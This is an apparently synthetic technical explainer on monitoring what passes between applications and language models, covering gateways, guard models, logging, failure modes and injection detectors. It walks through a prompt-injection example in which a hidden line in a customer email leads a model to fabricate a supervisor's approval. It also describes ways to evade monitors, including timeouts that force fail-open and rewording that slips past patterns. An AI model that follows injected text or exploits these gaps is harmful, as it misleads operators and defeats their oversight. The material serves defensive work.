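# Monitoring model inputs and raw outputs between an application and its models

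## What lies between an application and a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Most software that uses one runs separately from it. For example, a shop's help desk or a coding assistant sends a request over a network to a model run by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and gets a response back. The model boundary is the point where the request enters the model and the response leaves it. A monitor at this boundary is software that reads and records what passes in either direction. Some monitors also flag, change or block it. The monitor reads the raw output, which is the response before the application parses, repairs, filters or displays it.

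The boundary between an application and a model is an attractive place to monitor. All the information the model receives about a task and all of its output have to cross it, mostly as plain text.

### What goes into one call

A model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the application sends the whole conversation every time. When somebody asks a chatbot a third question, the request holds the first two questions, both answers and the new question. The application may also write earlier answers itself and present them to the model as the model's own.

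The conversation is only part of a model's input. Operators usually begin with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on the model's purpose and behavior. The application may add documents it has looked up for the question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), descriptions of the available tools, and the results of tools it has already run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles its input. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a note on file and network permissions, any instructions from a configuration file, further instructions gathered from several places, and a note of the current folder and command shell. The user's message follows, and might be just a request for a diagram. The input grows with every further call, and Bolin acknowledges that the total data sent over a conversation grows with the square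 of its length.

Resending the whole history with each request is wasteful, but it helps a monitor because a single request then shows nearly everything the model has to go on. However, providers now offer to keep the history themselves. OpenAI lets developers store a conversation on its servers or point to an earlier response by its identifier, and Anthropic has a similar feature in beta. A request may then carry only the newest message, and a monitor that needs the rest must have kept its own copy. Codex does not rely on stored history, mainly, Bolin writes, to keep requests stateless and to serve customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data. OpenAI's server also sets the order of the final prompt's opening parts and adds its own system message. Some items, such as the model's reasoning from earlier turns, are encrypted.

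### Tool calls and the harness

A model's text cannot by itself carry out an action such as issuing a refund. To let a model act, developers give it a list of tools, which are functions with names and descriptions of the arguments they take. The model can then respond with a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to run one of them. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the parts of this request as an identifier, the tool's name and an object containing the arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The application runs the function and includes the output in its next request to the model, along with the original messages and the tool call. The model then either makes another tool call, which repeats the cycle, or gives a final answer.

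The software that drives this cycle is called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the term broadly, as whatever determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs and when the work may stop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that the term has become common without a single agreed meaning. For monitoring, it is enough to define the harness more narrowly as the software that calls the model in a loop, runs its tool calls and returns the results to it. A system built this way is usually called an agent.

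Some tools do not follow the pattern. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and one request from an application can set off several searches there. The response lists the searches, but they are usually over by the time it arrives, so a monitor can record them but usually cannot prevent them.

### One refund, three models

A shop's support system might use three models. Model A summarises the customer's email. Model B reads the summary and the shop's records, decides whether to give a refund and, if so, issues a tool call. Model C writes the reply. A handoff occurs when one model's output becomes another's input, as when A's summary goes to B or B's decision goes to C.

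A customer writes that the kettle from order 4471, which cost £38, has stopped working, and asks for a refund. The system makes four model calls because B needs a second one to determine whether the payment went through.

| Call | What the monitor can read going in | What it can read coming out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model A | A's system prompt; the customer's email | The summary |
| 2. Model B | B's system prompt; A's summary; the order record; the refund policy; the description of a refund tool | A tool call: refund £38 on order 4471 |
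| 3. Model B again | Everything from call 2; B's tool call; the payment service's confirmation | B's decision, in words |
| 4. Model C | C's system prompt; B's decision; the customer's name | The draft reply |

That gives a monitor eight texts, the input and output of each of the four calls. It can only infer what happens between the calls and after the last one. The application fetches the order record before the second call, the harness contacts the payment service between the second and the third, and a mail server sends the reply after the fourth. If the lookup returns the wrong customer's order, the monitor sees an ordinary order record. If a bug cuts off the last paragraph of C's reply before it is sent, the monitor's copy still includes that paragraph.

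### Prompt injection

Suppose now that the kettle is two months old and the shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds after thirty days. Suppose also that the email contains a line, in white letters on a white background, with an instruction to report in any summary of the message that a supervisor has approved the refund. A person at the help desk would not see the line, but model A receives it like any other text. If A complies, B gets a summary that includes the false approval, finds the policy satisfied and issues the refund, which C then confirms.

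This is prompt injection, text from a user or an outside source that a model follows as an instruction, against the intent of its operator or user. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates direct injection, where the attacker can write into the system's user input, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the instruction in a web page or document that the system will read later. The kettle email is indirect, because its sender can reach the system only by writing to the shop. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the security company Barracuda described a similar attack in practice, an invoice email with a hidden block of text for the recipient's AI assistant. The attacker wanted the assistant to include an urgent change to a supplier's payment details in its summary, so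 that an employee would wire money to the attacker.

Prompt injection works because nothing in a model keeps instructions apart from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts models with databases. A database query with separate slots for values will never run a value as a command, whatever an attacker types into it. A language model has no such slots and predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C doubts that anyone will ever rule out prompt injection completely.

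In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few. The ranking therefore reflects practitioners' fears more than incident counts.

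### Monitoring, validation and action control

Three kinds of check can stand between a model's answer and its consequences. A monitor at the model boundary examines what went into the model and what came out. Application-side validation, which is part of the application's own code, checks whether the application can use the response: whether it parses, whether its values are permitted, and whether the user has the necessary permissions. An action control determines whether a particular operation may run.

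When the doctored kettle email arrives, validation passes B's tool call because the call is well formed, order 4471 exists, and £38 is what the customer paid. The action control also passes it because the shop lets the system refund up to £100 without a person's approval. Of the three checks, only the monitor reads the request to model A, which contains the hidden line.

A better action control would have checked the shop's own records for the supervisor's approval instead of using B's account. The refund would then have failed even if nobody had spotted the injection. *ActGov* (2026) describes a similar control. It sits between the model and its tools, intercepts each proposed call and gathers the context, including where the values in the call came from. The call runs only if it stays within the smallest set of permissions that the task needs and breaks no security rule. The control uses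 a language model only to label particular facts to which it then applies the rules.

Security specialists disagree about where to put the most effort. David C favours fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do, supported by logs, possibly of full inputs and outputs, because attackers will probably need several tries and the logs will record their failures. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of monitoring across the whole system as the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment. The kettle example supports David C's approach, because the shop could have written the rule in advance. It is much harder to write a rule that catches a misleading summary, or a reply that mentions another customer's illness, so a person or a model has to read the text.

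The component between an application and a model is often a guard model, which developers train or prompt to judge another model's inputs or outputs. Fixed patterns easily find email addresses and web domains but do badly with people's names, foul language or injected instructions, according to *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. A second model therefore reads the query and the response and sorts them into categories. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a well-known example. Such a model is no substitute for an action control. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine, where Llama Guard's verdict depends on the text around the command and not on whether the deletion can be undone. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) treats content safety and execution safety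 as separate problems and recommends tools for both.

Monitoring and validation sometimes check the same property for different reasons. When a reply is in the wrong format, validation code usually repairs it or queries the model again. FINOS lists the wrong format among the things to monitor, along with replies in an unexpected language, which it describes as a known attack technique. A monitor that receives only replies that passed validation will miss the ones that failed.

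Product labels are a poor guide to which check a product performs. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) sorts runtime controls into behaviour monitoring, gateways, guardrails that screen inputs and outputs, and access control. These guardrails act as monitors whenever they read model calls. A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes its traffic. The term describes where a check runs more than what kind of check it is, and a gateway can host any of the other three controls. Toyoda and colleagues point out that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits.

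### The boundary in an eight-stage workflow

Zhang and colleagues divide the work of a typical application into eight stages. Their "client" is the software that coordinates the rest, and it reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data.

1. The user submits a prompt.
2. The client asks which tools are available.
3. The client sends a combined prompt to the model.
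4. The model returns an intermediate response or a plan for using tools.
5. The client runs the tools and collects the results.
6. The client assembles the final prompt and sends it to the model.
7. The model returns its final response.
8. The client delivers the response to the user.

Stages 3 and 6 cross the model boundary on the way in, and stages 4 and 7 cross it on the way out. A monitor at that boundary can observe stages 2 and 5 only indirectly, when the tool descriptions and tool results appear in the next prompt, and it cannot observe stage 8. Retrieval from document stores and memory is a side stage, 3*, and its visibility depends on which component fetches the content. For example, the monitor can read documents that the client pastes into the prompt. In the refund system, model B goes through stages 3 to 7, while models A and C each make one call and stop.

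The paper, a position paper, sets out fourteen categories of threat but does not measure how common they are. Five concerns make up most of a boundary monitor's work. Prompt injection puts commands where there should be data, such as a line in a product review claiming that the user has authorised a payment. Harmful requests may come as a series, when a user asks for a phishing email, is refused and rewords the request until something gets through. Data leakage can be as simple as a personnel assistant answering a question about benefits with the chief executive's home address. Zhang and colleagues also count logs that store card numbers in plain text, which is a risk for anyone who records every call. Runaway use comes from prompts that keep a system looping, such as one that asks for ten tasks, ten sub-tasks for each and a web search for every sub-task. Faulty output includes a confident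 answer about today's share price from a model with no live data.

Other threats on the list largely bypass the boundary. An intruder who swaps the model's files for a poisoned version, or an insider who copies them, acts in the deployment infrastructure, and Zhang and colleagues look for traces in registry and access logs. OWASP's 2026 ranking, listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, has a similar mix. Injection, disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation all leave traces in the text of model calls. Excessive agency, where a system has more power than its task needs, calls mainly for action controls, and improper output handling, where an application trusts the model's text too readily, calls for validation.

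## Intercepting and recording a model call

A monitor has to be on a model call's path to read it. It can run inside the application, on a gateway between the application and the provider, or in the provider's own service. Its location affects how much of the call it can read and how easily an application, or an attacker who controls one, can bypass it.

### Where to install the monitor

The simplest monitor is a wrapper, a few lines of code around the function that sends requests to the model. Langfuse's *What is an AI gateway?* points out that code inside the application can also record why the application made a request, including the agent's earlier steps, the documents it retrieved and the tools it ran. (Langfuse sells such tracing software and also offers a gateway.) In the refund system, a wrapper could note that the order record in model B's prompt came from a lookup of order 4471,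 while a gateway would receive the record without its source.

A wrapper receives the raw output if the developer puts it around the network call itself. If it goes around a higher-level function that also parses replies and retries bad ones, it receives only the reply that function accepts. The wrapper also misses any call that doesn't go through it, such as one from a team member's script that contacts the provider directly. An intruder who takes over the application can switch the wrapper off.

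A gateway can cover every application in an organisation, whatever programming language they are written in. Each application sends its requests to the gateway's address instead of the provider's. Langfuse says its gateway works with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex once the user changes the address and key. That change is just as easy to reverse, and any application that still has a provider's key and a network route to the provider can bypass the gateway. The organisation therefore has to keep those keys out of its applications and block direct connections. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends similar controls, including firewalls and gateways around model interfaces, protection for keys, and regular audits of the traffic.

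Gateways leave some traffic unchecked. API7, a gateway vendor, warns that its content checks skip the routes for uploading and downloading files, and that its usage records do not show that the checks were skipped. Cloudflare, a network company, says its gateway checks only the prompt when it cannot identify the type of model in use.

The provider's own service is the hardest recording point to bypass, since every response comes from it. It also handles material that a gateway cannot read, such as the system message that OpenAI adds on its own servers and the encrypted reasoning that Codex sends back with each request, which a gateway can only forward. LiteLLM (2026), which makes a widely used open-source gateway of the same name, reports that follow-up requests failed in February 2026 when its software spread one conversation over accounts in different organisations. The encrypted items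 were valid only for the organisation that had created them.

Relying on the provider has two drawbacks for the shop. First, the provider decides what to look for and whether to tell the shop. Built-in safety features also vary between providers, as Liao notes in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, a post announcing Cloudflare's content checks. Second, each provider sees only the calls to its own models. If models A, B and C come from three companies, none of those companies can compare the customer's email with the refund. An application also loses a provider's monitoring when it switches to another company's model or to one on its own hardware.

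### One call through a gateway

Cisco documents the gateway design of its product DefenseClaw in detail. DefenseClaw includes a proxy, a program that relays traffic between two others. By default, the proxy runs on the same machine as the agent it monitors, OpenClaw. According to Cisco, the setup program edits OpenClaw's configuration so that its model calls go to the proxy. Suppose the shop's first call, which carries the doctored kettle email to model A, passes through a similar gateway.

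1. **Authenticate.** The application presents a key that the gateway issued. The gateway looks up which models the key may use and how much its owner may spend. It holds the provider's key itself.
2. **Normalise.** Providers use different formats for messages and tool calls. The gateway translates between them, so that the application needs only one format and one set of checks can serve several providers.
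3. **Scan the input.** The gateway checks A's system prompt and the customer's email.
4. **Forward.** If nothing blocks the request, the gateway sends it to the provider.
5. **Scan the response.** The gateway checks A's summary, and any tool calls, before the application receives them.
6. **Return a verdict.** The application gets the summary, or a message that the gateway has blocked the call.
7. **Log.** The gateway writes down what passed and what it decided.

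The second step can go wrong without anybody noticing. In July 2026, LiteLLM released a version that moved system messages from their place in the conversation to a separate field at the top when it sent Claude Code's requests to Amazon's cloud. The answers were still correct, but the change defeated prompt caching, a discount for text that the provider has already processed. The customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much per day. The request an application writes can therefore differ from the one the model receives, and a log should make clear which of them it holds.

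DefenseClaw can carry out the scans in three ways, which Cisco calls strategies. One uses only fixed patterns and rules. Another starts with patterns and can pass doubtful cases to a guard model, called the judge. The third runs the judge and the patterns in parallel and falls back on the rules if the judge fails. Cisco's remote inspection service can add findings. DefenseClaw then merges the results and applies a written policy, which sets how severe a finding must be to cause an alert or a block. The log entry for a scan includes the action, severity, reason, findings and the scanner responsible.

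DefenseClaw runs all its rules on a tool call in OpenAI's format, such as B's request to refund £38, and can block the call on a high or critical finding. It inspects tool results only from tools that the operator has listed as sensitive. If the shop forgot to list the order lookup, this check would miss an instruction planted in an order record.

### Observe mode and action mode

In observe mode, DefenseClaw logs its findings and lets the traffic continue. In action mode, it blocks the traffic. Suppose the scanner recognises the hidden line in the kettle email. In observe mode, model A still receives the email, B still issues the refund, and the finding stays in the log for somebody to read later. In action mode, A never receives the email. The shop keeps its £38, but its software gets a block message instead of a summary, and unless the developers planned for this, the customer may get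 no reply.

After a block, DefenseClaw also queues a sanitised notice and inserts it into the model's input as a system message. A monitor that does this changes the conversation as well as reading it, so its log needs to include the text it added.

A new operator has good reason to begin in observe mode, Cisco's default, because a few weeks of logs will show how many ordinary emails the rules would have stopped. The proxy is off until somebody enables it, and Cisco lists the judge as off too. An operator who turns on the proxy and changes nothing else therefore gets no protection, only a log of what fixed patterns found, plus any findings from the remote service if it is configured.

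Cloudflare's gateway offers a similar choice for each category of hazard. The operator chooses whether to check prompts, responses or both, then sets each category to ignore, flag or block. Flagging a prompt is equivalent to observe mode. The gateway sends the text to Llama Guard, which runs on Cloudflare's own servers, and each check carries the original request's identifier so that the two log entries can be matched. In Liao's example, a user asks how to steal company data undetected. Llama Guard classifies the request as a non-violent crime, and the gateway blocks it. The request never reaches OpenAI's model, so the customer pays for no OpenAI tokens. Protection against prompt injection was only planned at launch, so the gateway would probably have let the doctored kettle email through.

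### What a record of one call holds

OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for data about running software. Its term for the record of one operation, such as a single model call, is a span, which carries a start time and an end time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a model call and says which of them software should fill in. The second call of the refund, in which model B reads the summary and decides to pay, might produce this record:

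| Field | Possible content for call 2 | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Chat | Required |
| Provider | The company whose interface the request used | Required |
| Model requested | The name in the application's request | Required if available |
| Conversation identifier | A code for this customer's case | Required if available |
| Error | Blank, or "timeout" | Required after an error |
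| Model that answered, response identifier | The exact model version and the provider's code for the reply | Recommended |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum length of the reply | Recommended |
| Reason for stopping | B stopped to make a tool call | Recommended |
| Token counts | 2,400 in, of which 1,800 from a cache; 45 out | Recommended |
| System instructions | B's system prompt | Opt-in |
| Input messages | A's summary, the order record, the refund policy | Opt-in |
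| Output messages | Refund £38 on order 4471 | Opt-in |
| Tool definitions | The description of the refund tool | Opt-in |

Several routine fields are useful in an investigation. The stop reason shows whether the model finished its reply or hit the length limit. The model that answered may not be the one the application requested. The provider's name may also be wrong, because many services imitate OpenAI's interface and the recording software may mistake one of them for OpenAI. The conventions describe this problem and suggest also checking the model names and the server's address.

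The last four rows contain everything a content monitor needs, but under the conventions, software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the operator opts in. A default installation can therefore record token counts, timings and errors without any text. For the kettle email, such a record would show that model A received a few hundred tokens and returned a few dozen. The hidden line might have added thirty tokens to the input, too few for anyone to notice.

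Operators who do want the text can put it in the span. The conventions describe this as suitable for modest volumes and for systems still in testing. For production, they recommend storing the text elsewhere and leaving a reference in the span. The shop's engineers could then look up slow calls without being able to read customers' emails. Separate storage can also preserve text from calls whose spans are discarded. Busy systems often keep only a sample of their spans to save money, but under the conventions the function that uploads content should run for every call. That function may mask or change the text before uploading it. Software may also shorten long messages, so a stored prompt may be incomplete.

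The inference span has no place for a verdict, so a monitor has to add its own fields. A useful record would include the verdict, the reason for it, which checks ran, which version of the rules they used, and whether the monitor was observing or blocking. API7 warns that a lack of recorded findings on its file routes does not mean that a check took place. Listing the checks that ran would remove that ambiguity. If the monitor changes or withholds the response, the record also needs both what the model returned and what the application received.

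The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field, a format for evaluation results and a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions for generative AI now have a separate repository. TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, reports that the repository still lists their status as "Development". OpenTelemetry asks existing tools built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format unless the user chooses otherwise, so a search of old logs on the new provider field will silently miss their records.

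### When the monitor fails

If a scanner times out, crashes or returns something unreadable, the system either lets the traffic through unchecked (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

DefenseClaw fails open by default because, Cisco says, a malformed response "shouldn't take the agent down". Cisco's *Fail modes* distinguishes three easily confused settings. The first covers a faulty response from the gateway, the second covers a gateway that doesn't respond at all, and the third overrides the first for a single command-line session. An operator who changes only the first may believe that the system fails closed, when it would still let everything pass if the gateway stopped responding. DefenseClaw also always writes a local log file, so a record remains when outside logging services fail.

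Other products block content when inspection fails. According to NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration*, the connection between NVIDIA's software and Cisco's remote inspection service blocks content by default if the service fails or returns a malformed answer. Cloudflare's behavior depends on the operator's other settings. According to its *Usage considerations*, the gateway blocks the request if Llama Guard does not answer and the operator has set even one hazard category to block.

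Failing open risks more than the occasional missed email, because an attacker who discovers that some input makes the scanner time out can use it to bypass the scanner. If the system fails closed, the same attacker can use that input to shut down the help desk. The shop could set different rules for different calls. When the scanner is down, it could stop model B's refunds, because money is hard to recover, and hold model C's draft replies for a person to read. Whichever rule it picks, the shop should log that the check did not run, so that unchecked calls can be distinguished from those that passed.

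A fail-open setting does not help if the gateway itself goes down and the application has no other route to the model. LiteLLM's incident reports contain two examples from 2026. In April, a gateway's database stopped responding, and the attempt to reconnect froze the whole program, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, so the supervising system treated it as unresponsive and killed it. In September, a coding error roughly doubled the size of the gateway's records of failed attempts to reach a model with every retry. A second database was unreachable at the time, which caused the gateway to write the growing records to its log on every request. One process reached 61 gigabytes of memory, and the customer's users received thousands of errors. Langfuse advises a team with a single provider and moderate traffic to do without a gateway, partly because it is one more thing that can break.

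### Personal data in the logs

OpenTelemetry warns that recorded inputs and outputs are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. In the refund example, the customer's email is in call 1 and its summary is in calls 1, 2 and 3. If she explains that she needs the kettle for her mother's medicine, several entries will contain information about her mother's health. If she later asks the shop to delete her data, it has to find all of those entries, along with any copies sent to a scanner or an outside logging service.

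Logs can also expose access keys. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that when a customer's own add-on check returned the complete request, the gateway logged all of it, including headers with access keys in plain text. The keys appeared in spending logs and OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the logging system could read them. LiteLLM could not say how long this had gone on. Model calls still worked normally, so users had no outward sign of the leak.

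The safest fix is to remove secrets before the first write, so that no later copy contains them. However, the record then no longer shows exactly what the model received. Replacing a card number with a marker that gives its type and length preserves most of what an investigator needs, but masking free text the same way might remove the line that carried an injection. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small store of unmasked text that few people can read and that is deleted after a short time.

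### The gateway as a target

A gateway holds an organisation's provider keys in one place, so an intruder who controls it can use every model account and can read and alter every prompt and response that passes through. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz finds one such gateway, LiteLLM, in roughly a third of cloud environments. Of the 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that Wiz could reach over the public internet, 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no key at all. The scan did not cover gateways inside private networks.

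Wiz also found a flaw in the feature that lets administrators add their own content checks. Anyone with administrator access could use it to take full control of the server, and on a gateway with the default key, almost anyone could get that access. Another flaw let outsiders reach connected tools without a valid key, and Wiz saw attackers using it. LiteLLM has released fixes for both.

Careful configuration does not help when the gateway's maker distributes a corrupted version. This happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026. On 24 March attackers published two malicious releases on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software. The releases were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Their code searched infected machines for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.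 Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) reports that the code also installed a backdoor. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used on its own software. Customers who ran the gateway's official packaged image were not affected, because that image specified exact versions of its components.

The second attack, on 21 October, also reached the official images. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a file that LiteLLM published by mistake in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool for running agents. Staff removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker used this token to collect two engineers' tokens,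 disable the protections on the release system and point it at malicious code. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release under one stolen identity and approve it under another.

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its images so that customers could confirm where they came from. But in October its own release system signed the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have exposed it. Staying on an older version would have protected customers both times. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of the October package, which was on PyPI for about two hours. Some downloads were automated, so the number of victims is unknown,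 and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials gave access to.

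## Inspecting what goes into the model

A monitor that receives a complete model call still has to choose which parts to examine, and checking only the user's message can miss an attack. In the refund system, no user types anything to model A. Model A summarises the customer's email, and model B receives only the summary. If the application passes the email to A as a document, a monitor that checks only user messages could approve all four calls without examining any of the attacker's text.

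Kim and colleagues treat outside data, stored memory and third-party tools as separate routes of attack. Even a tool's name or description can contain an injection. A malicious instruction saved to memory in one session can reach the model weeks later, alongside a harmless question.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter has one detector for manipulative users and another for instructions hidden in documents. The document detector can also scan tool results before the model receives them. But the operator has to switch on the right checks in the right places. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers check only the user's input and skip the system instructions, search results and earlier conversation. This option probably avoids many false alarms on the developer's own instructions, but it leaves every retrieved page unchecked.

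### Labels of origin

Suppose the shop's application pastes A's system prompt and the customer's email into one block of text. The system prompt tells A to state in the summary whether a supervisor has approved the refund. The hidden line in the email tells A to state in the summary that a supervisor has approved the refund. The two sentences differ by one word, so a detector that reads the whole block will either flag both, raising an alarm on every email, or miss the attack. AWS asks developers to tag user input because a developer's instructions and an attempt to override them are "similar in nature".

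Labels let the monitor apply a different rule to each source. An instruction about how to write a summary is normal in the system prompt but suspicious in an email. A statement that a supervisor has approved a refund is good evidence if it comes from the shop's records, but not if it comes from the customer. Investigators can also use the labels to decide which source to look at after an incident.

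The application should attach the labels when it assembles the input, because they are hard to reconstruct later. By call 2, the false approval appears in model A's summary, in A's own words. *LMLineage* (2026), which traces sentences in an agent's input back to their sources, found that standard word-matching methods fail once a language model has paraphrased the text. The summary's label therefore needs to list both model A and the customer's email as sources. The same problem arises whenever one model's output becomes another's input.

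The simplest labels are tags in the text. Microsoft offers a check for indirect attacks in documents that the application has placed between document tags, and asks developers to escape special characters so that its safety system can parse the documents. But tags written in ordinary text can be imitated. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for passages that mimic a separator, because they can lead a model to treat the rest of a document as a new instruction. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a stricter scheme that marks the boundaries with reserved tokens, which ordinary text cannot produce. The model is trained to treat anything marked as data as material to read, even if it is worded as a command.

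Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft researchers, changes untrusted text to mark its source throughout. Microsoft reports that the technique cut the success rate of indirect injections from over 50% to below 2% in experiments with GPT models. The version in Prompt Shields, which is off by default, encodes documents in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. This makes the documents longer, and the model occasionally mentions the encoding in its reply. A monitor placed after this step has to decode the documents before searching them.

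Labels can also reduce false alarms. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined Sheltron, a small detector that accepts a source label along with the text. When Liu labelled harmless customer-service records as tool results instead of "other", the share that Sheltron flagged fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Its detection of attacks improved slightly on one benchmark but got worse on another.

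Even with perfect labels, inspecting inputs is difficult because some documents are supposed to influence what the model does. The kettle email contains a legitimate request for a refund, and a monitor that flagged every request in an email would stop the help desk from working. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to take the amount and the account from the bill, which may also contain a forged note about a service charge.

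ARGUS divides each incoming text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous, depending on whether earlier trusted material supports it. It keeps a graph of which texts led to which actions. Before any action that changes something, it traces the action's arguments back through the graph and checks whether the benign passages alone justify the action. On 320 attack samples that Weng and colleagues built, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. The agent still completed 87.5% of its tasks when there was no attack, and used about 24% more tokens. ARGUS also blocks actions, so the labels alone don't account for the whole improvement.

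### Detectors in order of cost

| Check | What it reads | What it computes | What it returns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and rate limits | Text lengths, field types, number of calls | Comparison with fixed limits | Pass or reject | An injection can be one short line |
| Character checks | The raw characters | Difference from a standardised form; number of invisible characters | Cleaned text and counts | A plainly written injection has nothing to clean |
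| Patterns | The text | Matches with stored expressions | Type and position of each match | Rewording escapes; innocent text matches |
| Trained injection detector | One passage, often limited to 512 tokens | A small neural network's estimate that the passage contains an injection | A score from 0 to 1, which the operator compares with a threshold | Unfamiliar formats |
| Guard model with a written policy | The passage, sometimes with the user's request | A language model's judgment under the policy | A verdict, often with a category | Attacks that the policy or question leaves out |

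The first three need no model, so a gateway can run them on every part of every call. Size limits control spending and also help because long inputs can make the model less likely to follow its system instructions. Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking tool results for unexpected fields, wrong data types and oversized strings. If the yes-or-no "dispatched" field in the shop's order record contains a whole sentence, something is wrong, whatever the sentence says. A length check would miss the hidden line in the kettle email because the line is short.

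Character checks detect text that a person and a model would read differently. Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, includes invisible characters and several ways of writing the same letter. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the difference between the original text and its normalised form, counting invisible characters, and measuring tokens per character, because disguised words tend to split into unusually many tokens. Emoji and Persian text legitimately contain invisible joining characters, so a nonzero count is weak evidence of disguised text. The kettle email would pass these checks too, because its hidden line uses ordinary letters. The only clue is their white colour, which is lost if the application strips the formatting before calling the model.

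Some patterns match secrets and personal data, such as access keys and card numbers. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes filters that can remove or mask sensitive information in a prompt before the model receives it. The shop would need to ensure that such a filter does not remove or mask order number 4471, because model B needs it to process the refund. No pattern would identify a sentence about a mother's medicine as health information.

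Other patterns look for injections. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used a simple set of rules for suspicious phrases as a baseline. In the main test, the rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, but they flagged 22.9% of a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related subjects. A larger set of patterns does better against blunt attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the patterns from prompt-shield, an open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. They caught about 92% of explicit orders to disregard earlier instructions but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections. The hidden line in the kettle email doesn't tell the model to ignore anything, so it belongs with the subtle injections.

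### Trained injection detectors

A trained detector learns from examples of attacks and harmless text instead of a list of phrases. Developers usually report its score on a public benchmark. Liu tested fifteen detectors on two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks to see whether those scores predict performance inside an agent. One benchmark, AgentDojo, covers banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, and the other, τ-bench, covers customer service for a retailer and an airline.

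Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without running a language model, which produced tool results certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls, and counted any result that differed from the clean version as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied attacks inside emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

The table gives results for some of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three show the share of injections caught when Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless texts in the same test. A low false-alarm rate matters because an agent reads far more harmless text than injected text.

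| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks this would stop | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
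| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

An operator who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard. On AgentDojo, PIGuard would stop most tasks at its default setting and miss almost every injection at the stricter one. In one false alarm, it gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool result containing only the words "Password updated."

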